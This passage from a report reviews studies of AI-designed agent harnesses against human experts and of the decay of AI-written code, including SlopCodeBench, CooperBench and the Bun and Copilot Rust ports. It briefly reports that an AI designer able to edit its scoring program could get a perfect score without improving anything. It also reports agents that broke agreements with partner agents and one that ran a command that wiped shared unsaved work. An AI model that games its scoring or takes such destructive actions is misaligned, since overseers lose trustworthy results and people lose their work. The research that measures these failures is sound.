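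A reviewer has to understand a plan to judge it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. But if the pattern holds for multi-agent systems, the best supervisors will be people who have designed such systems. A company that leaves all its design work to AI will then have no way to train new supervisors.

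## Whether AI designs multi-agent systems as well as human experts do

A company might accept losing the work that trains its supervisors if AI designed better systems than an expert. Few of the many experiments on automated design compare an AI designer with a human expert on the same job. In the clearest comparison, which used models that are now old, the expert's system beat the best automated one by more than 33 percentage points. In later experiments, AI-designed harnesses beat good general-purpose ones on some tasks and lost to them on others.

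### How automated design works

Automated design treats a harness as a computer program that AI can rewrite. The model inside the harness usually stays the same, whereas the training in *Avalon-M1* changed the model itself. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, use the following procedure:

1. People supply a set of tasks, a way to score the results, and a few working harnesses to start from.
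2. A program runs each harness on the tasks. It saves the code, the scores and the traces, which are records of every prompt, tool call and answer.
3. A coding agent, which can search files and edit programs, reads whatever it wants from these records, works out why some runs failed, and writes new harnesses.
4. The program discards any harness that doesn't meet the technical requirements, runs the others on the tasks, and saves the results.
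5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat. A typical run has 20 rounds and tests about 60 harnesses, and the researchers then evaluate the best ones.

For the company-research system, one candidate might add a fourth researcher, and another might make every agent look up the accounting year before it reports a figure. If the scoring compares each percentage with the correct answer, the second candidate will score higher, and later candidates can build on it.

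*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), an early automated method from 2024. In ADAS, a model writes new code for coordinating agents, and an archive stores each design with its score to guide the next attempt. AFlow, which came soon after, arranges designs in a tree, so the search can return to a promising design and try variations on it. It runs each candidate five times because the same design can score differently between runs.

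*Meta-Harness*, from March 2026, gives the AI designer, a coding agent, much more information. Testing one harness can produce 10 million tokens of records, and in the most demanding experiment the agent read a median of 82 files per round. Access to the full traces seems to matter a lot. In a text classification experiment, the median candidate was 34.6 percent accurate when the agent saw only earlier code and scores, 34.9 percent when it also saw summaries, and 50.0 percent when it could read the full traces. Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only in early 2026, when coding agents improved.

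Their best-known result is on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, the AI-designed harness completed 76.4 percent of the tasks. Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built harness that was a starting point for the search, completed 74.7 percent, or about one and a half fewer tasks. The public leaderboard lists another hand-built harness, ForgeCode, at 81.8 percent, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from its published code.

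The search also used the same 89 tasks that produced the final score. Lee and colleagues point out that human teams tune their harnesses to this benchmark too, and they checked the winning code for leaked answers. That makes the comparison with Terminus-KIRA reasonably fair, but it doesn't show how well the harness would do on other work. To measure that, researchers need held-out tasks, which they don't use until the design is finished.

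*Meta-Harness* also did well on held-out tasks in text classification and math. It classified 48.6 percent of texts correctly across three datasets, compared with 40.9 percent for the best hand-designed method, and it led 73.1 to 70.2 percent on nine datasets that the search had never used. On 200 olympiad-level math problems, its method for looking up similar solved problems beat a standard keyword search by 1.3 points. AI can therefore improve on published human designs without just memorizing the test. But these harnesses mainly control what a single model reads, and designing a multi-agent system involves more than that.

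### Six automated methods against a simple vote

Jwalapuram and colleagues tested six methods that automatically design teams of agents, including ADAS and AFlow. Of the other four, DyLAN picks the most useful agents from a group, MAS-Zero writes and revises a design for each question, MaAS chooses which steps to run, and MAS-Orchestra uses a trained orchestrator.

The main comparison was with repeated sampling, here a vote among five answers from one model. A team that can't beat such a vote has gained little from its organization. These are the results with GPT-5:

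| Test | Vote among five answers | Best of the six automated methods |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| Very hard mathematics | 33.9% | 38.2% |
| Fixing software | 57.1% | 56.0% |
| Research in a fixed set of documents | 83.9% | 81.6% |
| Finance problems | 57.0% | 63.0% |

The table favors automated design because it uses whichever automated method scored highest on each test. No method was consistently the best, and several cost about ten times as much as the vote. On the mathematics test, MAS-Zero scored 38.2 percent and cost $1,288, compared with $116 for the vote.

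Still, Jwalapuram and colleagues somewhat overstate the case against these methods. MAS-Orchestra scored 37.6 percent on the same mathematics test for $147, with an orchestrator that was already trained. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they ran only once, four automated methods beat the vote on the science questions. The researchers also shortened some searches to save money. ADAS normally runs for 30 rounds, but with GPT-5 it ran for 5 to 15 on four of the five tests.

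### An expert's design for the finance problems

Jwalapuram and colleagues created the finance test because the other tests might not suit teams. It has 588 problems, each with 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors. The system must find which investor could have reached a profit target first or, in some problems, last.

In one problem, an investor called Michael has made $540.14 on trades that cost $62,318.78. He has also sold 69 Nvidia shares at $184.84 each, and the problem asks when he could have bought them and still made at least 1 percent overall. If he paid *P* per share, his profit is 540.14 + 69 × (184.84 − *P*), and his total cost is 62,318.78 + 69*P*. The profit is 1 percent of the cost when *P* is $181.82, so he could have bought on any date when the closing price was at or below that. The system has to repeat this for every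 investor and compare the dates.

The researchers built their own system for these problems. One agent reads the problem and lists the investors, the target and the rule for choosing a winner. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant trades and prices, and a third does the calculations using only what the second one found. An ordinary Python program starts the agents, so no model has to decide which one works next. The program also handles all the investors at the same time and picks the winner.

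With GPT-5, the expert's system solved 96.5 percent of the problems, compared with 57.0 percent for the vote and about 63 percent for the best automated method. It cost $555, which was less than the automated method's $910 and a little more than the vote's $478. It helped weaker models less. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 26.1 to 36.1 percent, and GPT-4o stayed at about 22 percent because it kept making mistakes in retrieval and arithmetic.

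This is good evidence that human design skill can matter a great deal, but the experts had a big advantage. They had invented the test, so they knew how every problem was constructed, and they had deliberately made the problems easy to divide by investor. An engineer at a bank would rarely know a task that well. The automated methods had to work out how the problems were structured from 16 practice problems, or with no practice.

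The result is also dated, because the models are older and none of the six methods gave a coding agent full traces of earlier runs, as *Meta-Harness* does. Jwalapuram and colleagues didn't test a strong coding agent, which might notice that the problems divide by investor and write much the same Python program.

### Why the designs turned into votes

Many of the automated designs looked complicated but did little more than take a vote among answers. Jwalapuram and colleagues examined 14 final designs from AFlow and found that seven only ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. Four of those seven scored lower than the ordinary vote among five answers.

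One cause was that the researchers gave AFlow three building blocks for every test: ask the model, ask it to reason step by step, and combine several answers. A search limited to these is likely to end in a vote, and it can't discover the Python program that made the expert's system work. This is the sort of reason Drexler had expected people to keep defining the search space. But a larger space isn't enough by itself. ADAS could write any coordination code, and with GPT-5 it solved only 20.2 percent of the finance problems, far fewer than the vote did.

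Voting is also easy for a search to find, because it helps a little on almost any task. On the science questions, ADAS designs that included voting scored 1.3 points above the average design, while more specialized kinds of coordination added almost nothing. Dividing the finance problems by investor helps a lot, but only if several parts of the design are right at once. A half-finished version may score no better than voting, in which case the search is unlikely to develop it further.

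Luck makes this worse because the searches on the four standard tests used 32 practice tasks. One lucky answer therefore changed a design's score by about 3 points, more than voting typically adds. The scores of successive ADAS designs often peaked early and then fell, as they would if the early winner had mostly been lucky.

Other methods had teams whose members contributed little. In DyLAN, GPT-5 agents all agreed immediately in more than 90 percent of cases, so they had nothing to discuss. Giving every agent the same general role worked slightly better than assigning expert roles (54.4 percent correct versus 53.4 percent). In MAS-Zero, the model that chose the final answer strongly favored the answers it read first. It picked answers from later design rounds less than 15 percent of the time, so good designs from those rounds had little chance to help.

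### Better designs or just more attempts

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (July 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89 terminal tasks. The starting harness gave the model only a command line. Each method then had five rounds, enough for five attempts at a task or five versions of the harness.

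When the model had no tests to check its work, a single attempt with the starting harness succeeded 68.2 percent of the time. Making five attempts and letting the model choose one raised the success rate to 72.3 percent, while revising the harness gave 67.4 percent. Revision also lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 75.3 to 69.7 percent. When tests guided the revisions, the new harness succeeded 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 67.6 percent for the old one. Making five attempts and keeping one that passed the tests gave a success rate of 82.0 percent.

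That last figure isn't a fair measure of design, because repeated sampling could use the tests to pick its answer. Repeated sampling also needs tests and five attempts for each new task, whereas a company could find a better harness once and use it thousands of times. A better design should still help when the tasks change. Wang and colleagues therefore let the AI revise the harness on 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 percent both before and after the revisions.

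Automated revision worked much better on games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive visual games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover. Its score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number a person needs. Letting the agent revise its own memory, skills and tools while it played raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. Both scores are about 80 percent higher than those of agents that spent the same budget with a fixed harness. On one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100 after it wrote its own tools.

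Automated design may work well for games because they give frequent, detailed feedback and because these models still had plenty of room to improve. The smaller gains on another set of long games (13 percent for one model and 8.5 percent for another) fit this explanation less well, though those agents started from the companies' own well-developed harnesses.

The ARC-AGI-3 result doesn't show that AI outperforms human designers. The fixed harness was a reduced version of VISTA, a hand-built system, with its memory updates turned off. The full VISTA scored 59.3 with Claude Opus 4.8, so AI's further changes added about 18 points. Each improved harness was made for one game, and nobody tested whether it would help with another. VISTA's developers also report perfect scores on all 25 games with the stronger Claude Opus 5, which leaves little room for a better design to raise the score.

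### AI designers against ready-made harnesses

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, August 2026) measured how well AI models improve harnesses when the final tasks are hidden. Five models worked as designers, each using three coding tools on four kinds of task. The researchers ran each combination three times, for a total of 180 runs. The designer could change any part of a small Python harness and test its changes on practice tasks, up to a fixed limit. The researchers then scored its final choice on the hidden tasks.

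They report a normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that the designer achieved. If the starting harness scores *s*₀ and the final one scores *s*, the gain is

*g* = (*s* − *s*₀) / (1 − *s*₀).

A gain of 0.5 means that the designer closed half the distance to a perfect score. This is useful for comparing designers, but it hides whether the final harness was any good. Solving for the final score gives *s* = *s*₀ + *g*(1 − *s*₀). For questions about government financial documents, the starting score was 0.341 and the best average gain was 0.67, so the final score was 0.341 + 0.67 × 0.659, or about 0.78. The same calculation for all four tasks allows a comparison with the best of five ready-made harnesses that Ursekar and colleagues also ran:

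| Task | Starting score | Best average gain | Final score | Best ready-made harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial documents (OfficeQA) | 0.341 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Document research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 0.462 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 0.241 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| General assistance (GAIA) | 0.000 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

AI won on two tasks and lost on two. This wasn't a direct contest with experts, because people had built the ready-made harnesses for general use and nobody tuned them for these tasks. A specialist with the same practice tasks and number of tests might have done much better. The table also shows the best of 15 combinations of model and coding tool, which makes AI look a little better than a company could count on. On the other hand, the AI designers had to start from deliberately weak harnesses, and the one for GAIA didn't work at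 all.

Some of the improvement came from attempting each question more times. In one run on the financial documents, Claude Opus 5 made the harness research each question three times in parallel and merge the answers, and later versions of the harness raised this to six. The model also made repairs, such as recovering badly formatted tool calls. Earlier systems had also drifted toward repeated sampling, so the tendency isn't limited to older models.

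AI did better on GAIA when it started from good human work. Starting from a harness that scored 0.475, Claude Opus 5 closed 38% of the gap to a perfect score, reaching about 0.67. It reached almost the same score from a different harness that started at 0.596. Both results are well above the best ready-made harness's score of 0.51. So AI may be more useful for improving an engineer's design than for starting from nothing, at least on that task. On the terminal tasks, even the best result from a stronger start was only about 0.41.

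The average gain across all designers shrank as the starting harness got better. On GAIA it fell from 0.31 with the broken harness to 0.02 with the best one, and some designers made the best one worse. Experts may therefore have their greatest advantage in the last stage of improvement, which these experiments measure least well.

Newer models are better designers. Ursekar and colleagues tested five successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, from November 2025 to July 2026. The latest release clearly beat the earliest in all six comparisons, and the order of release closely matched the order of the gains. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the table probably understates what AI designers can do now. An eight-month trend is not enough to predict when they will overtake experts, especially since the benchmark includes no human experts for comparison.

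The AI designers also used few of the test requests they were allowed, with a median of 8 out of 200 per run, though these requests were large enough to use up most of the permitted practice attempts. Only 7 of the 180 runs asked for full traces. Designers that spent more of their time reading test results gained less, which seems to conflict with the large benefit from traces in *Meta-Harness*. Both findings could be true, because Lee and colleagues changed what the designer could read, while Ursekar and colleagues only observed what designers chose to read, and a designer may read more when its harness is performing badly.

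### Designs that fail on new tasks

An AI designer can overfit by improving a harness in ways that help only on the practice tasks. In *TransHarness* (December 1, 2026), Xia, Wang and colleagues used *Meta-Harness* to improve a programming harness on one collection of software tasks, raising its score by 2.0 points. The same change lowered the harness's score on a different collection from 73.2 to 69.0 percent.

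A revision can repair some failures and still do harm by breaking things that used to work. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the old harness solves, *r* the share of its failures that the new one repairs, and *q* the share of its successes that the new one breaks. The change in the overall score is

(1 − *p*)*r* − *pq*.

Suppose a revised harness solves 40 percent of the tasks the old one failed, but fails 20 percent of the tasks the old one solved. If the old harness solved 50 tasks out of 100, the revised one gains 20 and loses 10, for a net gain of 10. If the old harness solved 80, the revised one gains 8 and loses 16, for a net loss of 8. This helps explain why AI designers do well with weak harnesses and struggle with strong ones.

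On the new collection of tasks, the *Meta-Harness* revision turned failure into success in 12.7 percent of all runs and success into failure in 16.8 percent. Some of these changes would have happened by chance, because an agent doesn't always get the same result twice. Xia and colleagues designed their own method to turn fewer successes into failures. It compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, then writes a rule for when the agent should stop and recheck its work. In one case, after all of an agent's tests had passed, a rule prompted it to check whether the tests covered every requirement. The agent then found and fixed an error the tests had missed.

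This method repaired about as many failures, 13.0 percent, and broke only 9.7 percent. The score rose from 73.2 to 76.4, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the improvement runs from −2.4 to 8.8 points, so the gain might be luck. However, Xia and colleagues tried three models with two harnesses each on two benchmarks, and it would be surprising if a method that did nothing had raised the score in all 12 cases, as this one did, including those where the model's own developer had built the harness.

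The rules worked because they let the agent decide what to do. When Xia and colleagues replaced the advice to recheck with a specific correction, the score fell to 65.5 percent, well below the original harness's score. The method also needed varied experience. Rules learned from 25 or 50 tasks lowered the score on the new collection, while rules learned from 75 or 100 raised it.

To avoid harmful revisions, *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of recurring failures and records what it has tried for each one. It changes at most three parts of the harness at a time and counts a failure as fixed only after two more rounds without it. On held-out tasks from five interactive benchmarks, it beat the strongest competing method by 25.2 percent on average. Better tracking of failures and fixes may remove some weaknesses of earlier AI designers, even without better models.

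Held-out tasks don't catch every kind of overfitting. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes shortcuts that work across a whole benchmark. In the OfficeQA documents, tables almost always come just after a line that states the units, such as millions of dollars. A harness that directs the agent to look for the units there will also do well on the held-out questions, because they use the same documents, but it may fail at a company that puts its units in a footnote.

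Zhu and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by changing how a benchmark presents its tasks without changing the tasks or the answers. On 21 software tasks, an automated method called HarnessEvolve raised the success rate by 8.57 percentage points. The gain fell to 3.81 points after they changed the layout of the task descriptions and the order of some tool output. With five attempts per task, those gains amount to only nine and four extra successes, so the size of the loss is very uncertain. In a larger test with 208 artificial accounting tasks, HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points with the built-in shortcuts present and 3.0 with them removed.

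Their own method uses a second AI agent to search for changes that make the improvement disappear. The designer must then find a harness whose improvement remains after those changes. On the artificial accounting tasks, this raised the score without shortcuts from 15.2 to 38.3 percent. AI can therefore help find and correct overfitting as well as cause it.

Changing the model can also reduce an improvement. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, the best harness for the financial documents had a gain of 0.67 with the model it was designed for, but 0.46 and 0.17 with two others. A company that switches models often might have to repeat the search each time. That favors automated design in one respect, because an AI designer can start again overnight, while the company would have to pay a human expert for another project.

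Overfitting matters less if a company does the same work every day. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, had AI adapt harnesses for small, cheap models on seven routine business tasks. With three models per task, performance improved significantly in 16 of 21 cases. On one task, bringing departments' equipment requests within budget, the adapted harness raised a small model's score from 75.0 to 98.3 percent. A much larger model with an ordinary harness scored 97.3 percent, at about twelve times the cost. The AI designer wrote a detailed plan, removed unnecessary tools, and added a check that stopped the agent from sending the same message twice.

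Adaptation worked best when the tasks followed a stable routine. A bank that produces thousands of company reports in the same format may therefore get a good harness from AI, even if the design would be useless to a law firm. Yang and colleagues didn't compare the results with those from a specialist's design, but the bank might accept a design worse than a specialist's if the reports were accurate and cost a tenth as much.

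### What people supplied

In all these studies, people chose the tasks, decided how to score the results and set the budget. An AI designer that can edit the scoring program can get a perfect score without improving anything, so *HarnessOpt-Bench* and *ADIAS* both run the scoring separately from the workspace where AI changes the harness. Even in *Bad Genius*, where an AI agent changes how the benchmark presents its tasks, the researchers supplied checks that the questions and answers stayed the same.

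So people had already made two of the designer's seven decisions: what the system is for and how to measure success. This is easy to overlook in a benchmark because the correct answers come with the tasks. A bank would first have to decide what makes a company report good, then collect enough test examples.

The experiments also stop when the final score comes in, so they don't show how easily an owner could change the winning harness later.

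## Whether software written by AI fits together badly and decays faster

A harness can score well when it is new and still be hard to change a year later. In an Overcoming Bias post, Hanson predicted that this would happen more often with code-cubed, the code that artificial code writes. He said that data to test this should already exist, but that he hadn't found any. Later tests suggest that AI-written code repeats itself more than human code and gets worse as agents add to it, but they cover a few rounds of changes, not years of use.

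### Four signs of decay

Badly organized code tends to repeat itself, as when three parts of the company-research system each contain their own rule for when the accounting year starts. The three copies don't depend on one another, so code can have many copies and still have few dependencies between its parts. Hanson predicts that AI will write code of this kind.

The most direct measure of rot is how much money and time each later change takes and how many new errors it introduces. A final measure is how soon the owner gives up and rewrites the program. Hanson notes that refactoring, or reorganizing a program's architecture, is expensive but often worthwhile because it delays the rewrite.

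### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents by having them write 36 programs in stages, 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent receives the code it wrote before and a description of what the program should now do. It doesn't keep the earlier conversation, so it has to work out its old decisions from the code. The descriptions specify only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent chooses the internal design, and it can't see the tests.

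One of the programs searches source code. The first version handles only Python files and matches text. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches based on the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python's rules into the search procedure will have to rework it at the second stage and again at the fifth, while one that keeps each language's rules separate will have much less to change.

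The researchers measured two things. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions (named pieces of a program that each do a job) that are already complicated. Each function has a mass,

mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is the number of independent routes through the function, roughly the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. Erosion is the mass of all functions with complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

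Suppose a program has one large function with complexity 16 and 100 lines, so its mass is 16 × 10 = 160. It also has ten small functions with complexity 4 and 16 lines each, with a total mass of 10 × 4 × 4 = 160. Erosion is 160/320, or 0.5. If an agent adds a new feature to the large function, raising it to complexity 24 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 0.64. If the agent instead puts the feature in two new functions the same size as the small ones, erosion falls to 0.45.

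None of the 15 models got every stage of any program right. GPT 5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8 percent of stages. That figure is low partly because tests from earlier stages carry forward, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT 5.5 passed the main tests for the new feature at 66.8 percent of stages.

Erosion rose in 77 percent of attempts and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of complicated functions in a program went from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The model wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options instead of a shared routine. Across all the programs, duplication grew by 96 percent, while the other wasteful patterns hardly became more common.

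Hanson predicted the duplication but not the overgrown functions. By Hanson's argument, agents should have started new functions, but they kept patching new logic into existing ones. Neither measure directly counts dependencies between parts, but a program that runs mostly through one enormous function isn't very modular.

The average stage also cost 2.2 times as much at the end of a program as at the beginning, and the share of stages that passed the main tests fell from 64.6 to 35.5 percent. Decay may not explain all of this, since later features can be harder and a longer program takes more reading. Giving some agents a clean version of the program at the same stage would separate these effects from decay. Orlanski and colleagues didn't do this because they wanted agents to work with the results of their own decisions. They also cite EvoClaw, a test with 98 milestones in which pass rates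 fell from 80 to 38 percent.

### Human code as a yardstick

Code written by people also decays, so the researchers took the same measurements on 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 saved changes from each project's history.

| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| All agents | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
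| GPT 5.5 with a prompt against clutter | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a "like") scored about the same as projects with more than 10,000, so the gap between agents and people doesn't come from comparing agents only with famous projects. However, no human programmers wrote the same 36 programs, which would have been the fairest comparison.

Erosion also grew about five times as fast per stage in the agents' programs as per sampled change in the human projects. That ratio is hard to interpret because a stage adds a whole feature, while the interval between two sampled changes might contain one small fix or a year of work.

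The last row of the table counts against a strong version of Hanson's prediction. When the prompt listed habits that clutter code and should be avoided, GPT 5.5 wrote code that was less eroded than the average open-source project and only slightly more verbose. But it passed all the tests at 9.2 percent of stages instead of 14.8 percent. Such prompts mostly made the code cleaner at the start without slowing its decline, though GPT 5.4's code improved from start to finish with the same prompt. Orlanski and colleagues didn't test a rule that makes agents reorganize old code before adding to it, which would be the natural remedy if spare room is the cause.

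Newer models don't always write tidier code. Erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT 5.5, but it rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

The same study makes a rough comparison of real projects before and after January 2024, by which time programmers had begun to use AI widely. It covers 321 projects with at least three changes from each period. The typical project's verbosity rose by 0.002 and its erosion by 0.014, and 59 percent of projects were more eroded in the later period. The rise in verbosity is far less than an agent adds in a single stage, but the rise in erosion is about half of what an agent adds, although Orlanski and colleagues call both far less. The cause is also uncertain, because the comparison doesn't separate projects that used AI from those that didn't, and many projects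 become more eroded with age anyway.

### Two agents changing one program

Agents in a multi-agent system may also have to make their code work with code that another agent is writing at the same time. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents receive different features to add to the same program. They work on separate copies and can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's assignment. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. They had already written a joint solution for every group of features, so they knew the features were compatible.

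Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25 percent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. Messaging each other reduced clashing edits but didn't raise the success rate. Some agents left direct questions unanswered, and some agreed on where each would insert code and then put it somewhere else. Others repeated work that their partner had warned them about.

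This supports Hanson's observation that a group writes less integrated software than one mind does. It doesn't show that AI is worse at this than people, because no human pairs attempted the tasks, and human colleagues can normally look at each other's code before they combine it. Both models also date from 2025. Khatua and colleagues left out managers and fixed procedures to see how well the models cooperate without them. Two large projects from 2026 show what agents can do when somebody gives them a procedure.

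### Bun and the Copilot runtime

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner isn't a neutral witness, because Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

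The agents interfered with each other's work at first. About two minutes into the translation of 1,448 files, one agent set aside all the unsaved work in the shared folder, another brought it back, and then a command wiped it. Sumner had Claude rewrite the procedure to forbid such commands, and divided the agents among four copies of the code, 16 to each, so that 64 could work at once. Models that coordinate badly when left alone may do well under a few firm rules, although here a person noticed the problem and chose the fix.

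Sumner also made the main architectural decisions, which were to translate everything at once and to keep the old architecture. The Rust code was to look as if a machine had converted the Zig code line by line. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should appear in Rust, and Claude wrote up the discussion as a guide. After a trial on three files, one agent translated each file and two others looked for mistakes.

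The agents did make one large structural change. Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 parts that could be compiled separately, but the human-written code was full of circular dependencies, in which two parts each need the other. Agents decided where to move the code that caused them, and moved it. This exposed about 16,000 errors, which the agents then fixed. So AI can remove circular dependencies, at least when a compiler lists the remaining errors.

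Bun already had an unusually thorough set of tests. They were written in TypeScript, a third language, so they worked on the new version without changes. They make over a million checks on each of the three operating systems for which Sumner gives figures. He merged the new code only when every test passed. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

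As of July, the port was known to have broken 19 things that used to work, and the team had fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 older bugs. One of the 19, which the million checks missed, arose because an agent used a temporary number with a note to replace it later. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit the limit.

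Anthropic's programming agent has used the Rust version of Bun since June 17. The programmer Willison (2026) confirmed a month later that it was running on millions of devices, although Bun's own general release was still to come. That is a good record for a few weeks, but Sumner postponed most of the reorganization until after the release, so it is too early to know how much work later changes will take.

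GitHub's project is closer to multi-agent design because it rebuilt a harness, the Copilot runtime, which manages the sessions, tools and model calls of GitHub's programming agent. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) describes a port from TypeScript to 800,000 lines of Rust and writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Toub led most of the work, which took about three and a half months, $120,000 in model use and three weeks of his own time. The team wanted a runtime that software in six languages could include directly. Agents replaced one component at a time in the live product, and GitHub shipped 135 releases along the way. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) counts 128 separate sets of changes and mentions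 automated testing and human review. But *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that no person read all 800,000 lines.

GitHub's port was a better test of integration than Bun's in one way, because it was gradual and old and new components had to work together in every release. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new runtime was three to six times as fast, and faster still in an optional mode. These accounts all appeared within two months of Toub's, too soon to show how the code ages.

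### Why a port is an easier test

Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing program acts as a specification. An agent can run the old and new versions and compare their behavior. With a new system, people may not know the right behavior until they have tried several versions.

If agents translate the company-research system into another programming language, they will copy its division into finance, lawsuits and products, and the format in which each researcher reports. If a person has already added a shared definition of the accounting year, the translation will probably keep it, and a test will fail if it doesn't. Without that definition, the translation will reproduce the wrong settlement percentage, and every test that compares the two versions will pass. Either way, the agents don't have to notice that two parts of the system need a common definition.

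Hanson thinks brains have the skill of noticing that and artificial code lacks it. The Bun and GitHub projects show that AI can preserve, on a very large scale, the integration that people built up over years. *SlopCodeBench* is a better test of whether AI can produce integration, because agents make the early decisions themselves, but its programs are tiny in comparison.

### Whether decay matters if rewriting is cheap

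One reply is that owners of decayed software can have AI rewrite it. Rewriting used to be notoriously risky. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate could stretch past two years, because the old program kept gaining features that the new one had to copy. A rewrite that takes 11 days largely avoids this problem. Willison quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto as saying that Bun could now switch to almost any language "in roughly a week or two". Heavybit's August 2026 podcast *Durable Systems, Disposable Code with Chad Fowler* describes the system as a whole as the lasting asset and any particular version of its code as replaceable.

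A simple model shows when this reply works. Let *R* be the cost of a rewrite, and suppose that decay makes each change cost *d* more than the one before. If the owner rewrites the program after every *n* changes, rewriting and decay together add about

*R*/*n* + *dn*/2

to the average cost of a change. This is lowest when *n* = √(2*R*/*d*), and the added cost is then √(2*Rd*). Faster decay is therefore affordable if rewriting becomes cheaper by a larger factor. In these made-up cases, AI-written code decays five times as fast as human code but costs a twentieth as much to rewrite:

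| Case | Cost of a rewrite | Extra cost from each change | Changes between rewrites | Added cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human code | $200,000 | $10 | 200 | $2,000 |
| AI-written code | $10,000 | $50 | 20 | $1,000 |
| Human code, others depend on it | $400,000 | $10 | 283 | $2,800 |
| AI-written code, others depend on it | $210,000 | $50 | 92 | $4,600 |

In the first two rows, AI-written code is the better choice even though its owner has to replace it ten times as often. The last two rows add $200,000 to the cost of every rewrite for the problems it causes in other systems. AI doesn't reduce that added cost in this example, so the code that decays slowly is the better choice.

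Some of that trouble comes from undocumented behavior. Babushka (2026), in *Most rewrites serve the engineer, not the business*, compares old code to scar tissue. An odd-looking delay before a program tries again may have been added after a failure years ago, and a rewrite that removes the delay will bring the failure back. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, adds that what other teams expect of an old system often isn't in the code. An agent can read every file and not learn that payroll relies on a report arriving by 6 a.m.

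Stored data can cause the same problem. Suppose the bank keeps its old company reports, which give revenue for the twelve months to June 2025. A rewritten system passes all its tests but reports revenue by calendar year, so the next figure is for 2026, a period 18 months later. If the company is growing by 10 percent a year, a program that compares the reports will show growth of about 15 percent, and the bank may lend too much.

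In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software researcher van Deursen responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that set the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". He calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize several million lines in months. The speed now looks plausible, since Sumner's agents translated Bun at nearly 1.5 million lines a month. But van Deursen is also thinking of old systems in government and finance, and few organizations can count on having a million automated checks for such systems.

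A company that wants disposable code therefore has to maintain its tests and definitions, much as programmers keep source code and discard the compiler's output. The tests and definitions can decay too. If agents extend the tests by copying and patching, as they did with the programs in *SlopCodeBench*, the next rewrite will be based on a less reliable specification.

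## What people still decide in the most automated projects

In the Bun and GitHub rewrites, people chose the target and agents wrote most of the code. AI laboratories have extended this arrangement to research, and they can use their strongest models before customers can, so their projects are a good place to see which decisions people still make.

### What "led" means at Anthropic

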